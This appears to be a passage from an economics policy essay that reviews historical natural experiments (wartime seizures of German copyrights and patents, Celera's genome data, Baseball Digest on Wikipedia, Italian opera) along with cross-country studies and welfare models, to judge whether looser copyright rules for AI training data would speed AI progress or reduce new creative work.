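The experience of countries without patent laws does not prove that strict copyright is harmless to AI, because none of their governments required permission for nearly every input an industry uses, as some rights holders want. It also does not show whether people would write as much with weaker copyright protection. On that question, the evidence from copyright is less favorable to weakening protection than the evidence from patents. Moser (2015), in *Determinants of Creativity and Innovation*, describes her work with Michela Giorcelli on Italian opera. The Italian states that came under French influence by 1801 adopted French copyright law,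 while those that came under it after 1804 did not. Composers wrote substantially more operas where they had copyright, and the operas were more popular and lasted longer. Extending existing copyrights had no such effect.

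## What happened when protected material became free to use

Economists cannot use the world's fair records to separate the effect of rewarding inventors with patents from the effect of restricting what other inventors could use. But they have also found events that changed mainly the restrictions. In these cases, a government, a company or a quirk of the law made particular books, patents, genes or magazine issues cheaper or free for later users, while similar material stayed restricted. Comparing the two groups shows how much the restrictions had held back later work. This is the closest historical evidence on whether freer training data would speed up AI.

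### Two wartime seizures

In July 1942 President Roosevelt gave a federal official, the Alien Property Custodian, the power to take over enemy nationals' property, including copyrights. Germany was a leader in chemistry and mathematics, and most American scientists could read German. Under the Book Republication Program, the Custodian sold US publishers six-month licences to reprint German science books unchanged. After each licence expired he could license a competitor, so no publisher kept a monopoly on a title. Without the programme, German publishers would have controlled the average book until 1995.

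Biasi and Moser (2018), in *Effects of Copyrights on Science*, found that prices of the reprinted books in these two fields fell by 25% on average. The price of Beilstein's handbook of organic chemistry fell from $2,000 to $400 a set, and the publisher sold more than 600 sets.

They then counted the new publications that cited 283 of the books each year from 1920 to 1970. After the programme, the average book's citations in English-language works rose from 0.26 to 0.57 a year, while its citations in other languages rose only from 0.30 to 0.39. American science was growing quickly after the war, which could explain part of this gap, so Biasi and Moser added a second comparison with Swiss books. These covered the same subjects, mostly in German, but the Custodian could not seize their copyrights because Switzerland was neutral. Together, the two comparisons imply that the programme raised English-language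 citations by 67%. The version published in 2021 has the same figure, equal to 0.202 extra citations per book each year, according to the American Economic Association's *Increasing access to knowledge* (2021). That is only about 57 more citations a year across all 283 books.

The main reason for doubt is that publishers chose which books to reprint. The editor who picked titles for one of the two largest licensees left no account of his method. If he was good at guessing what American scientists would need next, citations to those books would have risen somewhat even without the programme. Biasi and Moser matched the reprinted books with Swiss books that had similar citation records, but they found only 39 suitable matches for 214 reprinted books.

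The war had also disrupted trade with Germany, though libraries still got some books through neutral countries. Part of the gain may therefore have come from libraries having a copy at all, rather than from the lower price. Biasi and Moser's estimates suggest this too, since they imply about 45% more citations for every 10% cut in price, which would be a very strong response to price alone.

Congress had done something similar with patents a generation earlier. Under the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917, the government confiscated German-owned patents, and from 1919 the Chemical Foundation licensed them to American firms. The firms licensed 727 of the more than 4,500 chemical patents. Moser and Voena (2012), in *Compulsory Licensing*, sorted nearly 130,000 US chemical patents from 1875 to 1939 into 7,248 narrow technical subclasses, 336 of which contained at least one licensed German patent.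 American inventors went on to receive 0.151 more patents a year per subclass in those 336 than in the others, an increase of 20–25%. French inventors, who could not use the licences, showed no such increase in the same subclasses, so a worldwide boom in those technologies is a less likely explanation.

The full effect took eight or nine years to appear because patent documents taught firms so little. In a 1923 court case, a chemist with degrees from Yale and Columbia failed to make a gout drug from confiscated German patents. The German company BASF had left essential details out of its patent on the Haber-Bosch process for making ammonia, and American firms needed almost a decade to replicate the process. Firms learned mainly by manufacturing. When the chemical company Du Pont held a licence itself, its later patenting rose about four times as much as when another firm held the licence.

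American firms chose which patents to license, and they may have chosen fields where demand was already growing, which would make the estimate too high. Moser and Voena argue that the choice probably made it too low, because firms took licences where American chemists were weakest. The estimate rose somewhat when they corrected for this by using all the patents that firms could have licensed, whether or not anyone did.

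A more recent re-analysis also finds a gain but makes its size less certain. *Alternatives to Parallel Trends*, a set of online exercises for a statistics textbook, compares subclasses that had equal numbers of patents in 1900. The gain is not clearly different from zero until the eighth year and becomes large only from the fourteenth. The method assumes that licensed and unlicensed subclasses would have followed parallel paths without the licences, but a joint test rejects parallel paths in the years before 1919.

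### Material that anyone could read but not freely use

Anyone can usually read a web page, and the legal dispute is over what else a developer may do with it. Two other studies examine similar restrictions on the use of material that people can already read.

The public Human Genome Project began in 1990 and put every gene it sequenced into the public domain. Celera, a private company, started its own effort in 1999 and published a draft of the whole genome in 2001. Anyone could view Celera's data after agreeing not to redistribute it or use it commercially. Drug companies paid between $5 million and $15 million a year for access, and any company that wanted to sell a product based on the data had to negotiate a licence. Customers paid to get the data sooner, knowing that the public project would sequence the same genes by 2003.

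*Intellectual property rights and innovation* (Williams, 2012) compared the 1,682 genes that only Celera had sequenced with 2,851 others that became public in 2001.

| Outcome per gene | Celera's genes | Other genes sequenced in 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific publications, 2001–2009 | 1.24 | 2.12 |
| At least a tentative link to a trait or disease by 2009 | 40% | 56% |
| A well-established link by 2009 | 4.6% | 7.3% |
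| Use in a diagnostic test by 2009 | 3.0% | 5.4% |

These gaps exaggerate the harm, because the public project deliberately sequenced the most medically promising genes early, leaving Celera with less interesting ones. Williams therefore adjusted for how much scientists had published on each gene before 2001. She also followed individual genes over time and found that publications on a gene jumped in the first year after it entered the public domain. Overall, she estimates that Celera's restrictions reduced later research and product development by 20–30%.

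Heidi Williams's cleanest test compares Celera's genes with one another. The public project sequenced 1,047 of them in 2002 and the other 635 in 2003, which made them free to use. Earlier publications on a gene don't predict which year the project sequenced it. Researchers soon published on both groups at similar rates, but knowledge of the 2003 group stayed behind. The gap was consistent with one extra year of restriction causing a permanent loss of one year of research.

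Williams's main reservation is that scientists may have switched to other genes. If so, total research fell by less than 20–30%, and the harm was that some scientists worked on their second choice of gene.

Later work also narrowed what her result implies. In 2019, Williams and the economist Bhaven Sampat reported that patents on human genes had, on average, no important effect on follow-on research. A plausible reason for the difference is that a patent makes the sequence public, whereas Celera's users had to accept a contract before they saw anything. So the best-measured harm in this literature comes from a contract, which copyright reform alone would leave in place.

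The other study comes closest to the case of copyright on the web. In December 2008, Google Books put every issue of *Baseball Digest*, an American magazine, online for anyone to read. Issues published before 1964 were in the public domain because their copyrights had not been renewed, as US law then required. Later issues were still protected. In *Does Copyright Affect Reuse?*, Nagaraj (2017) compared how Wikipedia's volunteer editors used the two sets. Both were equally accessible, so any difference should come from the legal right to reuse them.

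*Wikipedia readers get shortchanged by copyrighted material* (2017) reported that citations to the free issues rose 135% more than citations to the protected ones. An earlier draft, Nagaraj (2016), describes this as copyright reducing citations by over 135%, but a count cannot fall by more than 100%. The draft also reported that Wikipedia pages affected by copyright gained 20% less traffic than unaffected pages.

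Copyright held back the reuse of images much more than the reuse of text. An editor can read a protected article and restate a player's batting average in new words, because nobody owns the fact, but can't paraphrase a photograph. Copyright also did more harm to the pages of less popular players, presumably because there were fewer other sources about them. Jia and Nagaraj later found the same pattern in language models, which gained most from the full text of books that few people had reviewed.

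The study covers only one magazine about one sport, which is a narrow base for a general conclusion. The two sets of issues also cover different generations of players, and today's readers may be more interested in one generation than the other. The volunteers who run a free encyclopedia are probably more cautious about copyright than a company with a legal department, so the study may overstate how much the same rule would restrain an AI developer.

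### When stronger rights increased creation

All four of those studies found that restrictions held back later work, but none could show whether weaker rights would reduce the supply of new books, patents or magazines. The Italian opera study mentioned in the previous section examines that question.

Lombardy and Venetia adopted copyright laws in 1801, after Napoleon's victories had put them under French rule, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research digest *Copyright and Creativity* (2020). Other Italian states did not get such laws then because of the timing of his campaigns, which had nothing to do with music. Giorcelli and Moser (2020), in *Copyrights and Creativity*, found that copyright led to more and better operas. An early summary in Equitable Growth's *Morning Must-Read* describes the evidence as 2,598 operas that premiered in eight states between 1770 and 1900.

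The treated group was only two states, though, and they included Milan and Venice, both major centres of opera. French rule also changed much besides copyright. Composers could have moved premieres from states without copyright to states with it, which would raise the count in Lombardy without increasing the total number of operas. However, Giorcelli and Moser found similar results for other kinds of music.

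Longer terms for existing copyrights brought no comparable benefit. Whether this supports looser rules for AI depends on whether allowing developers to train without a licence is more like shortening a copyright extension or removing copyright altogether. Authors would keep their exclusive right to sell copies and lose only the prospect of licence fees from developers, which most had never expected to receive. In that respect, the change resembles shortening an extension. But if Judge Chhabria is right that models can flood the market with competing novels, authors would also lose ordinary sales, and their position would be closer to that of composers who had no copyright at all.

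Losing their American patent rights does not seem to have discouraged German inventors after the First World War. Baten, Bianchi and Moser found in *Does Compulsory Licensing Discourage Invention?* that the American licences were associated with 28% more invention in Germany. However, the licences covered only the US market, and the inventors kept their German patents.

Celera's history also suggests that protection can speed up research. The public project moved its target for finishing from 2005 to 2003 after Celera announced its plans. Williams accepts that the prospect of selling restricted data may have brought Celera into the race, and that the race may have sped up genetics as a whole. Her estimate of harm takes the company's entry as given, so it leaves out any benefit from that entry.

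### Scarce, costly and hard to replace

A restriction stops later work when someone needs a particular input, cannot afford it or cannot reach a deal for it, and has no substitute. For example, a scientist studying one disease needs the sequence of one gene, and no other sequence will work. Making the input free to use lets that project go ahead. If any of those conditions fails, the person pays, uses something else or already has the material, so making it free changes little.

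Differences within the studies fit this account. By 1956 both rich and poor libraries held the reprinted German books, while Swiss books, which still sold at their old prices, were concentrated in two wealthy research libraries, Yale and Chicago. Much of the gain in citations came from scientists at poorer institutions, who had lacked the books before.

In a trial described by Biasi and Moser, Davis and colleagues made randomly chosen articles in 11 physiology journals free to read. Scientists downloaded the free articles more often but did not cite them more within the next 12 months. Biasi and Moser object that a year may be too short to show an effect. Still, most people who write physiology papers probably work at institutions that already subscribe to the journals, so price had not been an obstacle for them.

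Money may not be the only obstacle to using protected material. In principle, Celera and a drug company should always have been able to agree on a price that left both better off, but Williams suggests several reasons why they did not. Celera could not tell how much a diagnostic test would cost to develop. A company that wanted a licence had to reveal its idea to Celera, which could then develop the product itself. Academics were free to use the data for non-commercial research, but one scientist told Williams she wasn't sure whether she could share it with her own graduate students.

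For cheaper access to help, the input also has to be something the user is short of. Cheaper books raised citations much more in mathematics than in chemistry. Biasi and Moser attribute the difference to mathematicians needing little beyond a pen, paper and the book, while chemists also need a laboratory.

### How far training data resembles these inputs

The text used to pretrain a frontier model is more like the words in *Baseball Digest* than its photographs. One book among millions is easy to replace, because the facts in it usually appear elsewhere.

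Like Yale's library, the largest developers already hold much of the material and can afford more. The gains in the book study came largely from institutions that could not afford the books.

A compute-optimal training run needs more compute to make good use of extra text, much as chemists needed laboratories to make good use of books. A developer whose run is data-constrained is closer to a mathematician, for whom access to books was the main constraint.

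Reading a work also differs from adding it to a training corpus. A mathematician who borrows a topology book with a problem in mind can find the right chapter and may learn a complete method. A developer adds the same book to trillions of tokens before anyone has asked the model a question, and the finished model may retain only traces of it.

Retrieval is more like reading, because the chatbot fetches a document when a user needs it. Freer access to journals for retrieval might bring gains like those Biasi and Moser measured, mostly to the scientists using the chatbot. It would make existing models more useful without bringing a better one sooner. Retrieval is also the use that Advocate General Szpunar thought could infringe publishers' rights.

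German firms received about 70% of US patents on synthetic organic compounds between 1900 and 1910, so the Americans who gained from the German patents were catching up, as the Swiss and Dutch had been. A frontier AI developer, by contrast, has no leader to follow.

There is no reliable way to convert a 67% rise in citations, which measures how much more other work uses a book, into how much earlier the best AI system would arrive. The Celera result allows a rough attempt because Williams measured a delay. Celera's restrictions lasted about one year for 1,047 of the 27,882 genes and two years for another 635. If each year of restriction delayed research on a gene by one year, the average delay across the whole genome would be about a month. This estimate ignores switching between genes, which would shorten the delay, and treats all genes as equally important. A serious loss for a few topics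 can still be a small one for the field, and the same may well be true of copyright's effect on a general model.

These studies might understate the effect of a reform for two reasons. Each event freed a few hundred or a few thousand items, whereas a statute would free nearly everything at once, including every book's substitutes. Also, Celera's terms held back a good deal of research even though it was a single seller with a sales department, and getting permission from the web's millions of owners could be much harder. But both points mainly concern the damage from a strict permission rule, which frontier developers in the United States do not face today.

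### Who would gain most

Small laboratories and universities lack money for licences, and in this they resemble the less affluent libraries of the 1940s. They are probably also more wary of legal uncertainty, like the scientist who worried about her graduate students. A law that clearly permitted training would remove both the fees and the uncertainty, though it would not necessarily let them share the collections they train on.

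Specialist models are the next best fit, especially in subjects where a few publishers own most of the good writing. Medicine is the most likely example, since a textbook on a rare disease may have few substitutes, as material about less popular baseball players did. But the experiment with opted-out medical sites showed only a small and uncertain gain.

In languages with little text online, a publisher's archive may be a large share of all the edited writing. Even so, the largest gain in the Norwegian experiment was under 7% on the team's tests, well below the effects in the historical studies. Test scores and citations are different units, but the gap is a reason not to apply the historical percentages to AI.

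Freer data for these groups could speed up frontier AI indirectly, by helping to train more researchers. Places within 25 miles of a reprinted German book produced almost 0.8 more mathematics PhDs a year after 1942 than before, according to the NBER's *Confiscation of German Copyrights Boosted US Math and Science* (2018). Libraries did not receive the books at random, so some of the increase may have come from universities that were growing anyway. If the books did contribute, a university that could train models on a good corpus might likewise produce more researchers, some of whom would go on to improve frontier models.

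That route is slow. Scientists began borrowing the reprinted books around 1946, four years after the programme started, and loans peaked around 1955. A university can download a newly released corpus in days, but a doctorate takes several years, and ChatGPT is only four years old.

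## Comparing countries and modelling looser rules

Some countries have let developers train on copyrighted works for years, while others still require permission. If looser rules speed up AI by much, the effect might appear in national data on AI models, research and new companies. Several economists have looked for it, and others have modelled how AI and the supply of new writing would respond to different rules.

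### Why Japan and Singapore settle little

Japan has allowed companies to train on protected works since 2019 and Singapore since 2021, but neither has produced a frontier model. The strongest models come from the United States, where courts are still deciding what the law allows, and the closest rivals, some months behind, come from China. This record is weak evidence against looser rules, because a frontier model also takes enormous computing power, money and experienced staff. *In the AI Race, Copyright Is the United States's Greatest Hurdle* (Hwang and Levine, 2025) puts the US share of the world's AI supercomputers at 75%, and legal freedom could not have made up for that gap. The record also can't show whether Japan would have fallen further behind under a stricter law.

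A company can also train in one country and sell in another. According to the UK government's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an assessment of possible reforms, officials know of no frontier training in British data centres, but British people use frontier models trained abroad. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, notes that UK law allows this, whereas the EU restricts models whose developers ignored its copyright rules when training elsewhere. Strict copyright in Britain therefore affects where developers copy training data much more than which models British people can use.

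It may be more telling that the leading American developers have mostly kept their training in the United States, even though Hwang and Levine list Japan, Singapore and Israel as safe havens for it. If American copyright law had greatly hindered developers, one would expect them to have moved more training to those countries. Perhaps American law already lets them do most of what they want, or perhaps moving would cost more than the extra data is worth. Either explanation suggests that looser rules would add little. This inference is not strong, though, because a developer that moved could still be sued over copies it had made in the United States.

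Britain's record is hard to interpret. British companies' share of notable AI models fell from about 11% in 2010–14 to 3% in 2020–24 and to zero in 2025, according to the UK government's assessment. British copyright law did not become stricter in that time, and in 2014 it loosened a little for non-commercial research. The same law could still have done more harm as developers came to need more text. But the government also names computing capacity and energy costs as possible causes, and the British AI sector more than doubled its output in 2024, to £12 billion, without any copyright reform.

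### Copyright rules and research output

Handke, Guibault and Vallbé (2021), in *Copyright's impact on data mining in academic research*, compared 42 large economies more systematically, using data up to 2014. They counted 18,441 academic articles on data mining, which includes much more than training language models, and divided each country's yearly count by its total research output. They then sorted copyright laws into four groups, according to whether an exception might cover academic data mining and whether any court had settled the matter. In the reference group, researchers needed the copyright owner's consent.

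Data mining made up a significantly smaller share of research in the countries that required consent. The comparison controlled for income per head, population and broadband access. An earlier version (Handke, Guibault and Vallbe, 2015) did not control for broadband access.

The most persuasive result is that, among countries that required consent, those with stronger legal institutions did less data mining. Well-governed countries usually do more advanced research, so a hidden effect of wealth or good government would probably have produced the opposite pattern. The result makes sense if researchers in law-abiding countries obeyed a rule that researchers elsewhere ignored.

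The study is still only indirect evidence about frontier AI. Its 18,441 articles cover 966 combinations of country and year, or about 19 each on average, so a few papers could noticeably change a small country's figure. The data end three years before the network design behind today's language models was invented. Handke and colleagues also studied academics, who can't move their work to another country or pay for a settlement as OpenAI or Anthropic can. And because they measured a share of research, their result could reflect researchers moving to other topics without doing less research overall, much as Swiss inventors without patents moved towards watches.

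Christian Peukert, an economist at the University of Lausanne, compared countries on four measures of AI activity in *Copyright and the Dynamics of Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (Peukert, 2025): research papers, contributions to open-source projects, patent applications and new companies. In an article for CEPA, a think tank, he explained that he had sorted the countries into three groups by how broad their copyright exceptions were. After controlling for income, population and research spending, he found that permissive countries produced 38% more AI patents and 32% more AI ventures each month than restrictive ones.

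Peukert's grouping is open to question because it puts the UK in the green group with the United States and Japan, while the UK government believes that current law effectively rules out training foundation models in Britain. Since Britain has the world's third-largest AI sector, moving it to a stricter group would probably narrow the gap. The analysis also doesn't control for venture capital, computing capacity or the presence of companies like Google. The strength of a country's AI industry may also affect its copyright rules, because companies in a country with a strong industry lobby for permissive rules, while a country that is behind may loosen its rules to catch up.

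Peukert later described the evidence more cautiously in *The economics of copyright and AI*, a December 2025 study for the European Parliament. He wrote that research output, patents and new ventures grew about 0.5% faster in countries with such exceptions, and that it is difficult to separate the effect of copyright from other differences between countries. He did not say what period the 0.5% covers. If it is monthly, a 38% gap would take more than five years to open; if it is annual, it would take 65 years.

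Douzenis nevertheless cites the 38% and 32% figures in *Copyright, AI training and the economics of innovation*, when presenting a comparison of seven Asia-Pacific economies by the consultancy Oxford Economics. Singapore had the clearest and most flexible rules and did well at every stage, from research to adoption. Australia had the least flexible rules and performed modestly in frontier research. A comparison of seven countries can't separate the effect of copyright from that of everything else, and Oxford Economics accepts in *How Copyright Frameworks Influence AI Competitiveness* (2026) that infrastructure, talent and investment remain critical. Douzenis himself writes that "legal flexibility on its own is not enough".

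None of these studies measures how soon the best model reaches a given level of capability. A country could gain a third more AI companies because it is easier there to build legal or medical tools on American models. That would be a benefit, but it would not make the next frontier model arrive sooner.

### The argument from competition with China

In March 2025, as the US government was preparing a national AI plan, OpenAI told it that the AI race would effectively be over if Chinese developers had free access to data while American companies lost fair use. President Trump made a similar case for permissive copyright law at an AI summit that July, according to Cooper, Martens and colleagues (2025), in *The Law and Economics of Generative AI and Copyright*.

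Hwang and Levine develop the argument more fully. American law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each work a company intentionally infringes. Training sets contain so many works that the damages could bankrupt a developer, and licensing every work is impractical even for the largest companies. If the courts ruled against developers, they would have to stop or leave the country, and China, whose government is helping its companies get data, would take the lead.

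The threat of damages has turned out smaller than it looked. Damages of $150,000 for each of the roughly 480,000 works in Anthropic's settlement would have totalled $72 billion. The company paid $1.5 billion, about 2% of that, and is still at the frontier of AI.

The claim that Chinese developers have more freedom is partly right. Hwang and Levine write that Chinese rules from 2023 require companies offering AI to the public to respect intellectual property, but exempt research and industrial uses. DeepSeek's paper on an image-and-text model lists Anna's Archive, the pirate library, as a source. Hwang and Levine conclude that the government cares more about political censorship than about copyright. Their conclusion is plausible, but Meta took books from the same library, so DeepSeek's use of it does not show that Chinese developers had an advantage. They would gain one if American courts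 enforced a strict rule and Chinese authorities did not.

Much of China's help with data has nothing to do with copyright. Its government is opening public datasets, setting up exchanges where companies can obtain data, and training people to label it. The US government could do some of this without changing copyright law, though Hwang and Levine complain that most federal records are still on paper in boxes.

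The weakest premise is that access to text determines who leads. American companies are ahead, with three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputers. Under the scaling formula, a Chinese developer with a third of its American rival's computing power would need only about 60% as much text for a compute-optimal run, so extra text would do little to close the gap. The calculation also partly supports the American companies' case, because the developer with more compute runs short of text first and would be hurt more by losing the same sources.

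If a strict permission rule limited developers to openly licensed text, the scaling formula implies they would fall three to eleven months behind, or one to three and a half months after allowing for progress from sources other than pretraining. Chinese developers are only some months behind American ones, so a delay of that size could eliminate much of the American lead.

But this is an argument against tightening the rules. It gives little reason to think that loosening them would extend America's lead, since no American court has yet ordered a frontier developer to license everything it trains on. The argument is weaker still because an American company facing a strict rule at home could train in a safe haven such as Japan. Building data centres there would take time, and the company might still need to show that it could sell the resulting model in the United States, but it would not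 have to give up the lead to China.

### Two projections for Europe

Companies with an interest in the outcome have also paid for estimates of the value of loose rules. Meta financed *The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026), a policy brief published in September by the Lisbon Council, a Brussels think tank. The brief projects that unrestricted text and data mining would add €1.2 trillion to EU output by 2035, and that the present opt-out rule would preserve €942 billion (79%) of this and lose the other €258 billion.

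Biga regards the opt-out as a reasonable compromise and doesn't recommend abolishing it. He mainly opposes a permission rule, under which so many owners would have a veto that developers could hardly use anything. Economists call this the tragedy of the anticommons.

The €258 billion gap depends on how much harm he attributes to opt-outs. He measures gains against a permission rule, so opt-outs yield €942 billion of a possible €1.2 trillion and cost Europe the other 21.5%. That loss is very large by the standard of the training experiments. Fan and colleagues found that respecting opt-outs removed 8% of the tokens and made no detectable difference to general ability. For an 8% loss of text to cause a 21.5% loss of economic gain, the gain would have to shrink almost three times as fast as the text. The scaling formula implies that a model's performance falls much more slowly than its supply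 of text.

Biga also counts the costs of uncertainty, such as doubt over which opt-outs are valid. These costs could deter small companies without making any model worse, but a fifth of the total gain still seems a lot to attribute to legal doubt about one rule.

Another industry study, Implement Consulting Group's *The TDM Equation* (2026), which Google and the technology trade association CCIA Europe commissioned, projects that generative AI will add €1.2 trillion a year to European output after ten years of adoption under the current opt-out rule. Biga thinks Europe could get the same €1.2 trillion only without limits. According to the study, €600 billion of the total depends on text and data mining. In June, CCIA Europe (2026) urged the European Commission to keep the existing exception and not to reopen the rules.

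Implement Consulting Group's €1.2 trillion comes from people and companies using AI, since it lists a further €450 billion in potential from innovation separately. Europeans can use a model trained in Texas, so they would lose much of that gain to a European copyright rule only if it made developers withhold models from Europe or sell worse ones there. Biga warns that strict rules would drive developers to other countries. That may be right, but a developer that moves its training abroad can still sell to Europeans. The EU's rule on models trained elsewhere makes those sales harder, so some loss is possible.

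The UK government looked at similar evidence in March and declined to put a money value on any of its options. It noted that the world market for training datasets was worth only about 1% of global AI investment in 2024. That figure leaves out data that developers copied without paying, so it is a poor guide to the cost of a strict permission rule. But it suggests that paying for data is not what currently limits spending on AI.

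### Counting works nobody has written yet

Biga's comparison leaves out the possibility that people will write less if developers can use their work for nothing. Peukert's study for the European Parliament puts this at the centre. He distinguishes the stock of existing works, which no policy can shrink, from the flow of new ones, which depends on whether creators expect a reward. In his model, the amount that users would pay for AI depends on both:

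A = σ^γ × S × μ^m

A measures the value of AI to users, S is the stock of existing works, and σ is the share of that stock developers may use. The exponent γ sets how much leaving out part of the stock lowers A. The last term measures freshness. In it, μ is the number of new works divided by the number needed to replace outdated ones, capped at 1, and m sets how much freshness matters.

Peukert then compares four rules by total welfare, which is the combined benefit to users, AI companies and creators, minus the costs of producing new works and running the system. Under a statutory licence, the law lets developers use everything for a fee that a public authority sets.

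| Rule | Existing works that developers can use | Payment to creators | Total welfare per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory licence | All | Fee set by an authority | $98.8 billion |
| Licensing market, permission needed | Those whose owners agree | Negotiated | $84.6 billion |
| Exception without opt-out | All | None | $79.8 billion |
| Exception with opt-out | Those whose owners have not refused | None | $73.9 billion |

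Biga and Peukert agree that an opt-out is worth less than a free exception, but Peukert puts the loss at about 7%, a third of Biga's figure. Biga treats a licensing market as the worst case, while Peukert ranks it above both exceptions because, in Peukert's model, the money creators receive keeps them producing.

A higher welfare total does not mean better AI, because much of the total is a transfer from users to creators. In the licensing market, creators receive about $32 billion, while the benefit to users falls to $54.9 billion, compared with $96.7 billion under a statutory licence. The effect on AI itself comes through A and is smaller than the effect on welfare. When creators receive nothing, welfare is proportional to the square of A, so the 7% welfare loss from opt-outs reflects a fall of only about 4% in what users would pay. Similarly, the 19% gap between a free exception and a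 statutory licence implies that stale data lowers A by about 10%.

Peukert calls the numbers stylised illustrations and warns against treating them as policy advice. They are also limited as evidence about speed. He takes algorithmic progress as given, so the model can't show the frontier arriving earlier or later. The formula has no dates, and it applies the whole penalty for stale data at once, although works go out of date over years.

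The third is the size of the fee. Under the statutory licence, AI companies keep about $2.3 billion and pay creators about $2.2 billion, nearly half of sales by the model's formulas. Peukert describes the best fee as modest. Giving up that much would leave a developer much less to spend on computing, which could slow the frontier more than the extra data would speed it up. If real sales are far larger than the model assumes, a much lower rate would raise the same amount.

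### Whether creators produce less

The assumption that unpaid creators produce less rests mainly on four studies of stock photography, which Peukert summarises. Lin (2024) found that photographers and illustrators produced 21% less on a platform that used their work for training, while output on a comparison platform stayed stable. Peukert and co-authors found that uploads to Unsplash, a free photo site, fell by roughly 20% after it released images for commercial AI use, and that new pictures became less varied and less novel. Goldberg and Lam (2025) found that images made without AI also fell by about 20%. Huang and co-authors (2023) found that contributions fell on a platform that introduced generative AI but rose on a competitor that banned it.

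These effects are similar in size, but the studies do not all measure the same thing. Goldberg and Lam studied a platform that had begun to accept AI-generated pictures, so its human photographers faced new competition whether or not anyone trained on their work. Huang's result suggests that some photographers moved to another site, which would reduce uploads to one platform but not the total supply of pictures. Peukert acknowledges that none of the studies can identify why contributors cut back.

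His summary nevertheless says, without qualification, that creators produce less after learning that developers train on their works. That seems accurate for uploads to Unsplash, but the site's photographers were already giving their pictures away. If they stopped uploading because they objected to the training, a small royalty might not bring them back.

For text, the larger threat probably comes from what AI produces. Peukert cites several studies showing that activity on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, fell markedly after ChatGPT appeared. People can now ask a chatbot instead of posting a question. Fagan (2026), in *Training Data Governance*, argues that AI summaries in search results also lead readers to visit fewer websites, threatening the income that pays for new articles. The evidence on news traffic is mixed. One early study that Peukert cites found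 that overall visits to American news sites stayed stable after Google introduced its summaries.

A strict rule on training would do little about these losses. Programmers would keep asking chatbots as long as the answers were good, whether or not AI developers had paid for the training data. The rule would help creators only if it made models much worse, brought in enough licence money to replace lost sales, or also covered the articles that chatbots fetch to answer a question.

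### Paying creators

Two papers from 2026 question whether stronger rights would keep creators working. *Market Design for AI* (Dai, Farboodi and colleagues, 2026) models a single AI company that buys content from many creators, who decide how much effort to put in after seeing the price. If the company can take the content for free, creators have little reason to make an effort. If creators have strong rights, the company still pays too little, because it is the only large buyer and profits from keeping prices down.

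The most original creators receive the lowest prices relative to the value of their work, which Dai and colleagues call the "originality penalty". This happens because the company wants data that represent people in general, and unusual work represents them less well. They also find a problem that develops over time. As the model improves, writers rely on it more, their work becomes more alike, and training on that work makes the next model worse. They propose an intermediary that bargains for all creators together and gives more of the money to the original ones. They present this as a benchmark because it assumes that the intermediary knows everything and acts only in the creators' interest.

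This long-run decline is possible in theory, but the model gives no date for it and leaves out the sources of progress that do not depend on creative work.

*Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) models a platform such as Shutterstock, which sells photographers' pictures and offers an image generator trained on them. The model has two creators, one better than the other. If the platform doesn't pay for data, it must keep the weaker creator's sales up, or she will leave and take her training data with her. If it does pay, her share of the AI revenue is enough to keep her there, so the platform lets the generator replace her sales altogether. Both creators gain, as does the economy as a whole, but customers lose.

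The important result for AI progress is that the generator is equally good in both cases, because both creators supply their data either way. This depends on a platform that can require its users to allow training on their data, and no one can impose that condition across the open web. But the result shows that paying for data need not reduce the supply. Norway's collective licence for press articles works on a similar principle.

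Copyright enforcement may help only up to a point. CRA, an economics consultancy, summarises another model in which moderate copyright litigation moves money to original creators and raises welfare, while too much litigation shrinks the supply of AI. In practice, payment often comes through private deals with a few large developers. Cooper and colleagues warn that exclusive deals keep new text from everyone else. Such deals would do more to keep the largest companies ahead than to bring better models sooner.

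### More text now and less later

If looser rules release text immediately but discourage future writing, their net effect on AI depends on the time horizon. Suppose the stock of usable text grows by 10% a year, the highest rate Villalobos and colleagues expect for the indexed web. Suppose also that a reform immediately adds 10% to the stock but leads people to write 20% less, as the photography studies might suggest. The stock would then grow by 8% a year, and developers would have more text than without the reform for about five years and less after that. If the reform added 27%, the upper estimate from the scaling calculations, they would have more text for about 13 years.

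Even once the reform left developers with less text than they would otherwise have had, the loss would stay small for a long time. Ten years after the smaller release, they would have about 8% less. That shortage would delay even a data-constrained run by only a few weeks, and other kinds of progress would shorten the delay.

A 20% fall is also a high guess. It would have to apply to all writing, and most writing, such as forum posts and product reviews, is unpaid. In the United States, creators already know that companies train on their work without asking, so some may have cut back. A law confirming that the practice is legal would change their expectations less than the first news of it did.

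Token counts don't measure how current the text is, which matters more in some fields than others. Peukert cites an experiment in which personalised news recommendations lost their advantage after a day and a half without fresh data on what the reader had clicked. Novels and mathematics go out of date far more slowly. Scientists, who write much of the most useful technical material, rely more on salaries and grants than on copyright for their income. News is more exposed to looser rules because newspapers depend on readers and advertising. If looser rules did reduce the supply of journalism, later models would probably know less about recent events well before they became worse at reasoning.
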